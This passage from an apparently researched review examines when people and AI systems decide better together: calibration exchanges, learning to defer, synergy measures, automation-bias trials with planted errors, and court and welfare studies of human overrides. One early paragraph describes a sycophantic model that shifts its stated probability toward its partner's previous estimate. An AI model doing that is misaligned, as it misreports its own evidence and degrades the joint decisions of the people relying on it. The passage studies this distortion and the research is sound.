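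They also tested the idea on four language models, without people. Two copies of the same model each saw half of a small maze and had to choose the next move together. For three of the four models, exchanging stated probabilities worked no better than exchanging only their chosen moves. The researchers then used 100 other mazes to learn how each model's stated probabilities differed from the truth, and corrected the probabilities before passing them on. After four rounds, the models solved at least twice as many mazes as with uncorrected probabilities. Part of the gain came from a pattern in the mazes. The right move was almost always down or right, and for one model, a rule against going up or left worked about as well as the correction. Exchanging full responses, including the reasoning, worked worse than exchanging corrected probabilities, and the models solved almost no mazes that way.

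Sycophancy damages such an exchange because it counts the partner's opinion twice. Suppose that a model's evidence, including what it has learned from its partner, supports 60%, and the partner's last estimate was 80%. In the distortion that Shi and colleagues studied, the model might add half of the partner's distance from 50% and report 60 + 15 = 75%. When they combined this distortion with overconfidence in small networks trained on the mazes, performance fell from round to round. A correction that took account of the partner's previous message restored nearly all of the lost performance.

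### Exchanges with people

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, object that agreement protocols treat the person and the AI as equals, even though the person is responsible for the decision and chooses whether to consult the AI and when to stop. They would therefore judge the AI by two standards, regardless of whose answer prevails. The AI should rarely rule out a correct answer the person is already considering, and it should often supply the correct answer when she has missed it.

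They tested this with 50 people in 1,000 short exchanges. Participants saw a cluttered picture for one second and guessed how many shapes of one kind, such as triangles, it contained, giving a range of three whole numbers. An AI that had analysed a blurred or otherwise degraded version replied with its own set of possible numbers. Participants looked again for half a second, revised their range, received a second set from the AI and gave a final answer. In one version of the system, participants who had started with the right number in their range dropped it 5.1% of the time when the AI had kept it in its sets, and 35.3% when the AI had left it out. In another version, participants who had missed the right number found it 35.8% of the time when the AI included it, and 6.4% when it did not.

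Pictures that confuse the AI may also be harder for people, so the AI's sets may not fully explain these gaps. But the researchers assigned participants to the versions at random, and those whose AI was allowed to rule out more correct answers abandoned more correct answers themselves. Exchanging answers with an AI can evidently help people correct their mistakes, but it can also lead them to give up answers that were right.

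People can find it hard to combine even a well-calibrated AI's advice with their own judgement. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), participants guessed whether a card was red or black with help from an AI that was equally accurate in every group. Their final guesses were less accurate in the groups where the AI's confidence was less well aligned with their own, although an ideal combination of the two would have been about equally accurate in every group. Conversation calibration addresses a related problem by requiring each party to be right given what the other has just stated, not only on average.

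### Sending each case to one party

Dividing the cases avoids the conversation. Suppose that half of a clinic's X-rays are of children and half of adults. A doctor reads 90% of the children's X-rays correctly but only 50% of the adults', while an AI is right on 80% of both. Alone, the doctor is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. If the clinic sends her the children's X-rays and gives the AI the adults', the pair is right on

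0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 80% = 85%.

The overall scores are the same as in the earlier 70/80 example, but here somebody knows which kinds of X-rays the doctor reads well, and nobody has to decide who is right about a particular X-ray.

Computer scientists call the automated version learning to defer. An algorithm learns from past cases which ones the AI should answer and which should go to a person. According to *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025), early methods estimated the confidence of both and chose the person when hers was higher. Later methods train the AI and the rule together, so that the AI becomes good at what the person finds hard. Suppose a developer could retrain the clinic's AI to read 90% of adults' X-rays correctly but only 60% of children's. Its overall accuracy would fall from 80% to 75%, but the pair's would rise to 90%. The best AI for the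 team may therefore be less accurate on its own than an AI designed to work alone.

The rule can also choose among several people. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested this by using recorded human labels for small photographs, with added errors, to simulate three experts who were each right about 44% of the time. A simple rule let the AI handle the cases on which it was at least 50% confident and sent the rest to an expert at random. The learned rule was more accurate and had a lower combined penalty for errors and consultations, partly because it found the expert who suited each picture. It could not have done this from the experts' average accuracies, which were nearly identical.

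Sorting mistakes are expensive, however. If the clinic's rule sends every X-ray to the wrong party, the pair is right only 65% of the time. If it sorts correctly with probability r, the pair's accuracy is

0.85 × r + 0.65 × (1 − r) = 0.65 + 0.20 × r,

so the clinic needs to sort more than 75% of the X-rays correctly to beat the AI alone. That is easy when the patient's age decides, and harder when the rule depends on how confident each party claims to be. Many methods also assume that the person who receives the cases is the same one whose record trained the rule. A new doctor may be good at adults' X-rays and poor at children's.

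Even perfect division of the cases has a limit, because each answer comes from one party alone. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) illustrates this with a task in which the machine and the person each see one of two facts needed to choose among four answers. For example, suppose an engine has a fault in one of its four corners. The machine can tell left from right, the mechanic can tell front from back, and each guesses the rest. Each is right half the time, so even if every case went to whoever would get it right, they would find the fault only 75% of the time. If they exchanged their probabilities for the four corners, they would find it every time. Exchanging estimates is therefore better when the parties hold different parts of one answer, while dividing the cases is better when each is good at different cases and there is little time to talk.

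### When the pair beats both

Campagner and colleagues have worked out formal conditions for synergy that apply however the parties combine their answers. They come down to whether each party's errors get corrected more often than its right answers get lost. When a shared answer always stands, this can be put in terms of the four outcomes of a disagreement:

- the pair beats the AI if correct self-reliance is more frequent than under-reliance;
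- the pair beats the person if correct AI reliance is more frequent than over-reliance.

Synergy requires the doctor and the AI together to get more cases right than either would alone. Of 100 X-rays at the clinic, the AI alone reads 80 correctly and the doctor alone reads 70. When the doctor reads the 50 children's X-rays and the AI reads the 50 adults', they get 85 right. On the children's X-rays, the doctor corrects 9 of the AI's errors and loses 4 of its right answers, a net gain of 5 over the AI alone. On the adults' X-rays, the AI corrects 20 of the doctor's errors and loses 5 of her right answers, a net gain of 15 over the doctor alone.

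Because only these balances matter, a team can achieve synergy even if its members have biases. Campagner and colleagues found that synergy is possible despite automation bias as long as the person and the AI tend to make different errors. They also cite a proof by Peng and colleagues that no rule can generally achieve synergy if it considers only each party's overall accuracy. A rule needs more information than that, but a little can be enough. Suppose that 20 of 100 patients have a disease, that the doctor correctly classifies 70% of the sick patients and 70% of the healthy ones, that the AI correctly classifies 80% of each group, and that their errors are independent. A clinic that diagnoses the disease only when both report it will classify about 86 patients correctly, more than either would alone. This works because the disease is uncommon and the doctor and the AI rarely both give a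 false alarm for the same patient. But the clinic will miss about 9 of the 20 sick patients, whereas the AI alone would miss 4, so the gain in overall accuracy may not justify the additional missed cases.

In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) raise this as a general problem with synergy, which they call complementarity. A person who is right 40% of the time and an AI that is right 45% of the time achieve complementarity if they are right 50% of the time together, but their results for some group of patients may still get worse. The measure ignores how large the gain is and how much time and effort it takes. It also requires knowing the right answers, so a doctor can't use it to decide whom to believe about the patient in front of her.

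They keep the idea of synergy but use it as evidence of reliability. If a team has repeatedly outperformed both of its members on a task, its way of working is more likely to be reliable. Together with other evidence, such as whether the team meets professional standards and copes with software updates, this record can give a patient or a regulator a reason to accept the team's conclusions. They add that teams should aim for gains that justify the effort. This defence is sound but modest, because it treats synergy as something to check afterwards, and the doctor still needs another guide while she is deciding.

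That guide has to come from honestly reported confidence or from a record of who does well on which cases. Confidence is the weaker basis when either party benefits from having its judgment used, since a vendor that wants its program to handle more cases has a reason to let it overstate its certainty. A record is harder to manipulate, but once the cases are divided, each party's record stops covering the cases sent to the other. A clinic that sends all adult X-rays to the AI no longer finds out how well its doctors would have read them. It would have to keep sending a random sample of X-rays to both to check whether the division still makes sense.

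## Can people tell good machine advice from bad?

A doctor may not learn for months whether a program's advice was right. In an experiment, researchers can choose cases whose answers they already know, mix wrong advice with right, and see which advice people accept. *AutoAnalysis* is the largest collection of experiments on people working with generative AI, which writes text or makes images. In October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. On average, people did better with the AI than without it, but where researchers had also tested the AI by itself, the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone.

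The analysis expresses both findings as Hedges' g, which is

g = (average score of one group − average score of the other) / standard deviation of the scores,

with a small correction because small samples exaggerate differences. The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical score lies from the average. If people working alone average 60 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.5 means that people with the AI average 65. Dividing in this way puts minutes saved, diagnoses and story quality on one scale, though half a standard deviation can matter a great deal in one task and hardly at all in another.

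For augmentation, g was 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with an AI does better than about 70% of people without one. For synergy, g was −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). The synergy estimate comes from only 171 results in 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone.

The same team had found this pattern before. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, most of them on older AI that did not generate text or images. Augmentation was 0.64 and synergy was −0.23. The two collections share almost no studies, so the later one is a fairly independent confirmation. Their confidence intervals overlap, so the results don't show that synergy has become worse.

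Neither average is a good guide to how any particular pair will perform. Results varied between experiments far more than chance would explain, and leaving out 8 unusual experiments of the 54 changes the synergy figure in *AutoAnalysis* from −0.35 to −0.20. AI agents also did most of the work, including searching for papers, deciding which to include and copying out the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. An AI from a different developer agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions to include a paper, and found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size in 30 papers. That is reassuring about the numbers, but two AI systems can misread a paper in the same way. The augmentation figure may also be somewhat too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies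 with disappointing results go unpublished.

In the analysis, AI helped people more when it was better than they were at the task. Pairs in which the person and the AI handled different parts of the work showed more augmentation and more synergy. Augmentation was also greater when the AI explained its answers. These comparisons are exploratory, and each was made separately without correcting for the number of them. Experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in many other ways.

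### Who is better alone

In the 2024 analysis, pairs of a person and an AI did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after hearing from the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI.

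One experiment used the same screen layout and pool of participants for several tasks, and the AI was right 73% of the time on each.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The bird result is good evidence that participants could tell when the AI was right. Someone who followed the AI in a fixed share of disagreements, regardless of who was right, would have scored between 73% and 81%. To reach 90%, participants must have followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. If the AI's errors and the participants' own errors were independent, only one of them was right on about 36 of every 100 pictures, and participants gave the right final answer on about 31 of those.

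Participants could have achieved the hotel result without telling good advice from bad. Following the AI in a random 78% of disagreements would also have produced 69% accuracy. If the participants' and the AI's errors were independent, as that calculation assumes, exactly one of the two was right on about 48 of every 100 reviews. Participants got about 29 of those right, and the AI alone got 33.

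But the split between better people and better AI could also appear if everyone were equally discerning. Suppose that a person accepts half of the right advice that contradicts her and a fifth of the wrong advice. In the earlier example, where she is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the pair scores

56 + 24 × 0.5 + 14 × 0.8 = 79.2,

just below the AI alone. If she is the one who is right 80% of the time, the numbers of disagreements change places, and the pair scores

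56 + 14 × 0.5 + 24 × 0.8 = 82.2,

which beats both. She is equally good at sorting advice in the two cases. Her habit of keeping her own answer when in doubt does little harm when she is the better party and a lot when the AI is. The 2024 split therefore can't show by itself that experts are better judges of advice, although the bird experiment suggests that they sometimes are.

### Planted errors

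In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether radiologists would reject bad advice. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these suggestions came from a new AI system, but the researchers had made them up. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

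Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience:

| Radiologists | Right rating when the suggestion was right | Right rating when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Some of the gap may come from right suggestions helping rather than wrong ones harming, since the comparison doesn't include unaided reading. The study also had no consequences for patients, and 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than Sánchez would expect from a system in clinical use. If suggestions were wrong 5% of the time and the radiologists responded in the same way, the inexperienced group would get about 77% right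 overall, only 3 points below its score with right suggestions. The loss would fall entirely on the few patients for whom the suggestion was wrong, and nobody would know in advance who they were.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) found that training doesn't remove the problem. In the trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically diagnosed six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

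The doctors who got sound advice on all six cases put the right diagnosis first 90.5% of the time, and those who got flawed advice on three of them did so 76.1% of the time. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both got sound advice, the overall gap of about 14 points means a gap of about 29 points on the other three. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. But after 20 hours of training, doctors evidently still over-relied on the machine a good deal, even though they were free to ignore it.

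Bad advice misleads people whether it comes from a machine or a person. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels. Similarly, participants in Yaniv's trivia experiments, which involved no machines, could barely tell helpful advice from harmful advice.

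An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. One study tracked the eye movements of 10 British breast-screening readers. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers found a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but unlike the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, it also tested readers without AI, so the drop is easier to attribute to the AI.

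### Right advice that goes unused

People also reject good advice, or never obtain it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All the doctors could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, their final diagnosis and what they would do next. Expert graders scored the answers without knowing which doctors could use GPT-4.

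Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the adjusted difference of 2 points could easily have been chance. GPT-4 working alone, however, had a median of 92%, and the researchers estimated that it scored 16 points higher than doctors without it.

Some of the doctors may have ignored good advice, but the trial can't show how often they saw a right answer and rejected it, because the researchers didn't ask them for a diagnosis before they consulted GPT-4. The doctors also had to get the answer out of the chatbot themselves, and 8 of the 50 had never used such a tool. When the researchers tested GPT-4 alone, they used a refined prompt and entered the full case. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-4, since it gave points for each piece of evidence listed, and a chatbot can fill in a long form without getting tired. The trial took place in late 2023 with a model now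 several generations old, so the 92% is out of date, but people may still have trouble getting good answers from newer models.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence of under-reliance in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They varied what professional radiologists could see when assessing a case. Showing them an AI's predictions didn't improve their performance on average, but giving them contextual information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of what they had seen for themselves. The August 2026 revision of the paper keeps these findings.

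A hypothetical example shows how the two mistakes combine. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before anyone looks at the scan. After looking at it, the radiologist estimates 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI's estimate is 90%, or 9 to 1, and already accounts for everything she noticed, so she should accept 90%. If she treats the two estimates as independent, she counts her own observations twice. She multiplies the odds, 9 × 1/4, and gets 69%. If she also underweights the AI's estimate, treating its odds as only 3 to 1, she gets 3 × 1/4, or 43%, and concludes that the patient is probably healthy.

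This mistake differs from not knowing which advice is good. A radiologist who makes it would combine her judgment with the AI's badly even if she were excellent at reading scans and the AI's confidence were fully justified. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless such mistakes can be corrected, it is better to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. However, when a case goes to the AI alone, any contextual information that only the radiologist has is lost.

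### An assistant that listens to the consultation

Written cases give doctors all the relevant facts at once, whereas in a real consultation they have to ask for them. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, came closer to a real consultation. Thirteen Spanish family doctors spoke to 260 simulated patients, voiced by a language model. In 140 consultations, chosen at random, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. After each consultation, the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses.

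The right diagnosis was among those the doctors gave in about 75% of consultations with the assistant and 62% of those without, after adjustment for differences between doctors and cases. The doctors had no reference sources in either condition, so the gain over ordinary practice might be smaller. Counting only the first diagnosis, the gain was about 9 points and could have been due to chance. The company that makes the assistant supplied it and is one of the researchers' affiliations. The consultations took place in the spring of 2025, when the assistant ran on models that OpenAI has since replaced.

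As a control, the study also ran the assistant in the background of consultations where the doctor couldn't see it. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw the suggestion made the same mistake 57% of the time, compared with 40% for doctors who didn't see it. Doctors who saw the suggestion would therefore have made most of these mistakes anyway. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, with 51 such consultations in one group and 47 in the other.

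The published counts also allow a rough estimate of how well the doctors told right suggestions from wrong ones. If the assistant's main suggestion was right in all the other consultations, doctors who saw it gave that diagnosis first 82% of the time, compared with 64% for those who didn't. So when the suggestion was right, about half of the doctors who would otherwise have given another answer adopted it (18 of 36 in every 100). When it was wrong, a little over a quarter did (17 of 60). The doctors were apparently more likely to adopt right suggestions than wrong ones, but the samples are so small that the true difference could be much larger or zero.

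The assistant seemed to help most with hard cases. It raised accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter and lowered it by 8 in the easiest. However, Cusacovich and colleagues defined a hard case as one that the unassisted doctors in the same study got wrong. A case that those doctors missed partly through bad luck counts as hard, so the assisted doctors will appear to have gained even if the assistant did nothing. The reverse happens with easy cases. The pattern is plausible, but this definition probably exaggerates its size.

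### Explanations and ease of checking

An explanation can help a person reject bad advice only if she can see that the explanation is bad. Sánchez points out that many explanations of AI output are produced after the prediction and only approximate the calculation that led to it. They can change when the input changes slightly, and two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A fluent explanation of a wrong diagnosis may make the diagnosis more convincing.

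The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations had no significant effect on augmentation or synergy, but the meta-analysis *AutoAnalysis* found greater augmentation when the AI explained itself. Greater augmentation doesn't necessarily mean that people got better at telling good advice from bad, because their scores would also rise if explanations only persuaded them to defer more often to an AI that was more accurate than they were.

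How easily a person can check the advice may matter more than whether it comes with reasons. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading by two people. In a colonoscopy trial, doctors found a precancerous growth in 55% of patients when a system marked possible growths in real time, against 40% without it. Sánchez suggests that AI helps in such tasks because it points to a particular spot that the doctor can quickly inspect. Checking a proposed diagnosis of a complicated illness takes nearly as much thought as making one.

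This is a hypothesis, and the Swedish trial tested a whole way of organising screening, which also cut the reading workload by 44%. But the hypothesis would explain why people did badly in several of the experiments with planted errors. A suggested rating of an entire mammogram gives the radiologist nothing specific to look at. She also can't inspect a mark that the AI didn't make, which may be why the British readers missed so many of the cancers it had failed to mark.

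### Showing how sure the machine is

A display of confidence could help even a person who has no idea when the AI is wrong. Suppose that the AI is right 80% of the time overall, but 95% of the time on half of the cases and 65% on the other half. If it labels them correctly, a person who is right 70% of the time on both halves can follow the AI on the first and rely on herself on the second. The pair is then right on

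0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%,

which is better than either alone. The AI has done the sorting for her.

Vaccaro and colleagues nevertheless found no significant effect of showing the AI's confidence in the older experiments. One possible reason is that the labels are often poor. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite 2024 research in which language models, when asked how confident they were, mostly gave figures between 80% and 100% whether or not they were right. People can't use a label that barely varies to decide which cases to check. They may also ignore a good label or, as in the card experiment described earlier, find it hard to combine with their own confidence.

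The best recent evidence is more encouraging. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors trained in using AI assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. As in the earlier trial, three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a percentage and a red, amber or green light for each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

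The researchers based the light on the average of ratings by three language models from different families, not on ChatGPT's estimate of its own confidence, so the doctors were in effect getting a second opinion on ChatGPT's advice. This may be why the display worked, since a system is badly placed to notice its own mistakes. But the researchers planted the errors, and other models may detect those more easily than the errors language models make naturally, since they may make the same ones. The result is promising, but it comes from one small trial, which tested the general accuracy figure and the light together. Its single overall score also doesn't show whether a misleading light led some doctors to reject sound recommendations.

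Dratsch has proposed similar safeguards for radiology. According to the Radiological Society of North America, he suggested showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. His mammogram study measured the problem but did not test these remedies.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another proposal is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. A radiologist who has already rated a mammogram can compare a wrong suggestion with that rating. Sánchez describes good practice as forming hypotheses first, treating the AI's output as one piece of evidence and checking any disagreement. He presents this as a framework that researchers have yet to test.

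Existing evidence suggests that deciding before seeing advice is not enough to help people tell good advice from bad. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses, then revised their rankings after using an AI. Accuracy improved for 65 of them and got worse for 26. Both groups reported being influenced by the AI more than the students whose accuracy stayed the same did. They could tell that the AI had changed their minds, but not reliably whether the change was an improvement. Participants in Yaniv's experiments also answered before seeing advice, and they were still poor at separating good advice from bad.

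Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice from the start, so neither measured the effect of deciding before seeing it. Deciding first may well reduce over-reliance by making people more attached to their own answers. That attachment would help the radiologists resist the planted errors, but it would hurt the doctors who made little use of GPT-4. Deciding first therefore makes most sense when advice is often wrong, or when people are also required to investigate each disagreement.

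### Poor discernment or little left to add

Synergy is hard to achieve when an AI is much better than its user, even if the user has good judgement. Suppose a doctor is right on 74% of questions and an AI on 92%, with independent errors. Out of every 100 questions, only the AI is right on about 24 and only the doctor on about 6. To beat the AI, the doctor has to pick the right answer in more than 80% of these 30 or so cases, compared with 63% in the 70/80 example. Even perfect judgement would gain only about 6 points over the AI alone.

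The real margin may be even smaller, because people and machines make some of the same mistakes. The family doctors in Spain gave the assistant's wrong diagnosis 40% of the time without having seen it.

But if the AI only left people little to add, the synergy would be about zero rather than −0.35. A person with nothing to contribute can match the AI by following it every time. She does worse than the AI only if she rejects its right answers more often than she corrects its wrong ones. A little of the shortfall is a statistical effect. Researchers compare the pair with whichever party scored higher in the experiment, and the higher of two scores tends to be partly luck. If a person and an AI were equally good, and each average came from 50 people or runs, this would make an equally good pair look about 0.08 standard deviations worse, which is too small to account for the result.

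Part of the rest comes from advice that never reached the person, as probably happened in the trial by Goh and colleagues, and part from people who combined good information badly, as the radiologists in Agarwal's study did. Neither is quite a failure to recognise good advice. Better prompts or an assistant that listens to the consultation would help advice reach the person, and a rule for weighing the person's opinion against the machine's would help people combine the two.

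When people can see a machine's advice and have to accept or reject it, their main weakness still seems to be telling good advice from bad. The bird experiment shows that they can do this to some extent, but the experiments with planted errors suggest that they often fail when they have no easy way to check. Newer models may make this weakness harder to measure and correct. As models make fewer mistakes, following them blindly works better on average, and users get less practice at noticing the mistakes that remain.

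## Do human overrides improve decisions in practice?

Researchers who plant errors in an experiment know which advice was wrong, but courts and employers usually can't find out, because they see only the result of the choice they made. Nobody learns whether a defendant detained until trial would have returned to court, or how long a rejected applicant would have stayed in the job. This is called the selective-labels problem because outcomes, or "labels", exist only for the cases that somebody's decision selected.

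The missing outcomes can make advice look better or worse than it is. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants, of whom 20 would fail by missing a court date or committing a new offence. A judge detains 20 of the 100. If she chooses well and 12 of those 20 would have failed, only 8 of the 80 she releases do, so the algorithm's failure rate appears to be 10% when it is really 20%. If she chooses badly and only one of the 20 would have failed, 19 of the 80 do, and the rate appears to be about 24%.

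Some courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so different judges see similar defendants on average. If one judge releases nearly everyone with a low risk score, researchers can use her defendants' behavior to estimate how similar people detained by a stricter judge would have behaved if released.

### Overrides that made decisions worse

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. ERE's *Tests Are Better at Hiring Than You* puts the number of hires at 300,000. The researchers couldn't observe how rejected applicants would have done, so they compared managers who had similar applicants to choose from. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations made worse hires on average. If most of them had been acting on good information that the test lacked, their hires should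 have been better. The study compares managers' average results, so it doesn't show that every override was a mistake.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases handled by 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between 2016 and 2020. A simple points system scored each defendant's risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, and recommended detention for about one defendant in six. The judges overrode 18% of its recommendations. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

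A judge might override the algorithm only because she is stricter than its designers, which would reveal her preferences but not her accuracy. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

effect of overriding = misconduct rate among those the judge released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share

The court's records contain the first rate but not the second, because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained. To estimate the second rate, the researchers took all the defendants at or below a given risk score and plotted each judge's release rate for them against the misconduct rate among those she released. They drew a line through the 62 points and extended it to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone in the group went free. They repeated this for different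 scores to get the algorithm's expected results at each judge's release rate.

The judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The 69% estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points.

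The figures also give no sign that the judges were detaining the riskier defendants. Of the defendants they released, 15.9% committed misconduct, but the researchers estimated that the rate would have been 14.7% if everyone had been released. If both figures are right, the 17% of defendants who stayed in jail would have committed misconduct about 9% of the time. The margin of error is wide enough that they may have been as risky as the defendants who went free.

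The evidence against the typical override is strong on this narrow task. The law in that city lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct, so other aims can't easily justify their overrides. The result was similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new arrests, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. Judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to treat white and non-white defendants with the same risk more equally.

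### Who overrides well

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. The differences between judges largely persisted over time, so luck alone doesn't explain them. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, a judge whose earlier record predicted one extra point of misconduct relative to the algorithm had about 0.7 extra points in the later half.

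Individual estimates were still too noisy to say exactly which judges were good. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared the judges who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm with all the others, who on average did better than it. The better group didn't override the algorithm more or less often, and had no more years of experience. Gender, race, political party and having a law degree didn't predict who was in the better group. Only a career in law enforcement did, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in it.

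The difference between the groups apparently came from private information, meaning anything a judge knew that the algorithm did not take into account. To test this, the researchers trained a model for each group to predict its decisions from the facts the algorithm used. If the judges had followed these models, misconduct rates would have been nearly the same for both groups. In reality, private information helped the better judges outperform their model but led the weaker judges to do worse than theirs.

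The weaker judges differed from the better ones partly in how they used the reports they received before each hearing. They were especially reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more willing than the better judges to release people with aggravating factors, such as a threat to a victim, which did predict it. In a survey about when they required money for bail, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race.

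Weaker judges also reacted to vivid events that had almost no bearing on the risk posed by the defendant before them. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed after such cases.

On this evidence, a useful override relies on a fact that the machine lacks and that actually predicts the outcome. This resembles Meehl's broken leg, but the bail judges' facts were less decisive, and the better and weaker judges presumably all thought their facts mattered. The study leaves much of the difference unexplained. The weaker judges' misconduct rate was 3.5 points above the algorithm's, and only about 1 point of that is explained by their predictable use of everything the researchers coded from the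 reports. The better judges' advantage probably didn't come from watching defendants closely, because judges in this court usually decided before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes.

### Correcting a faulty score

People who screen reports of child abuse often have more information to work with. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether a report needs an investigation. Since August 2016, a tool has used county records to give them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will later be the subject of another report or go into care. The tool marks the cases with the highest predicted risk of care for mandatory investigation, and workers need a supervisor's approval to dismiss them.

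A technical fault caused the tool to calculate some scores from wrong inputs, often recording a zero where the family had a history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault as a natural experiment. They recalculated the score each family should have received and compared it with the one the workers saw, in a study of 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

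Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. If they had simply followed the tool, the two rates would have been equal. Workers investigated cases that deserved the mandatory label about equally often whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

Workers were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of the cases that the tool marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it marked as mandatory by mistake. Below the top scores, they showed no clear ability to recognise when the tool had exaggerated the risk.

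After the county introduced the tool, the share of cases deserving the mandatory label that workers investigated rose from 58% to 71%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. The workers were therefore paying some attention to the tool, and not just investigating more families to be safe. When they investigated cases with an underestimated score between 11 and 15, social workers offered the family services more than half of the time, compared with 15% for other cases in that range. This suggests that the overrides found families with real problems. But the recalculated score is only a prediction, an offer of services is another human judgement, and nobody knows what happened in the families that workers chose not to investigate.

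De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons for the workers' success. The workers heard the call and could open the county's records themselves, so they still saw the family history that the tool had recorded as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. People who start the job with the tool in place may not learn to read the records as well, and the study doesn't show whether they would catch the same errors.

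### Alerts that clinicians did not act on

The problem is different when a language model used at work usually gives sound advice, because most overrides are then likely to be mistakes. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o in both studies described here. It reads a clinician's notes during the visit and displays a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge, but she can then leave her decision unchanged. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship and see patients on their own.

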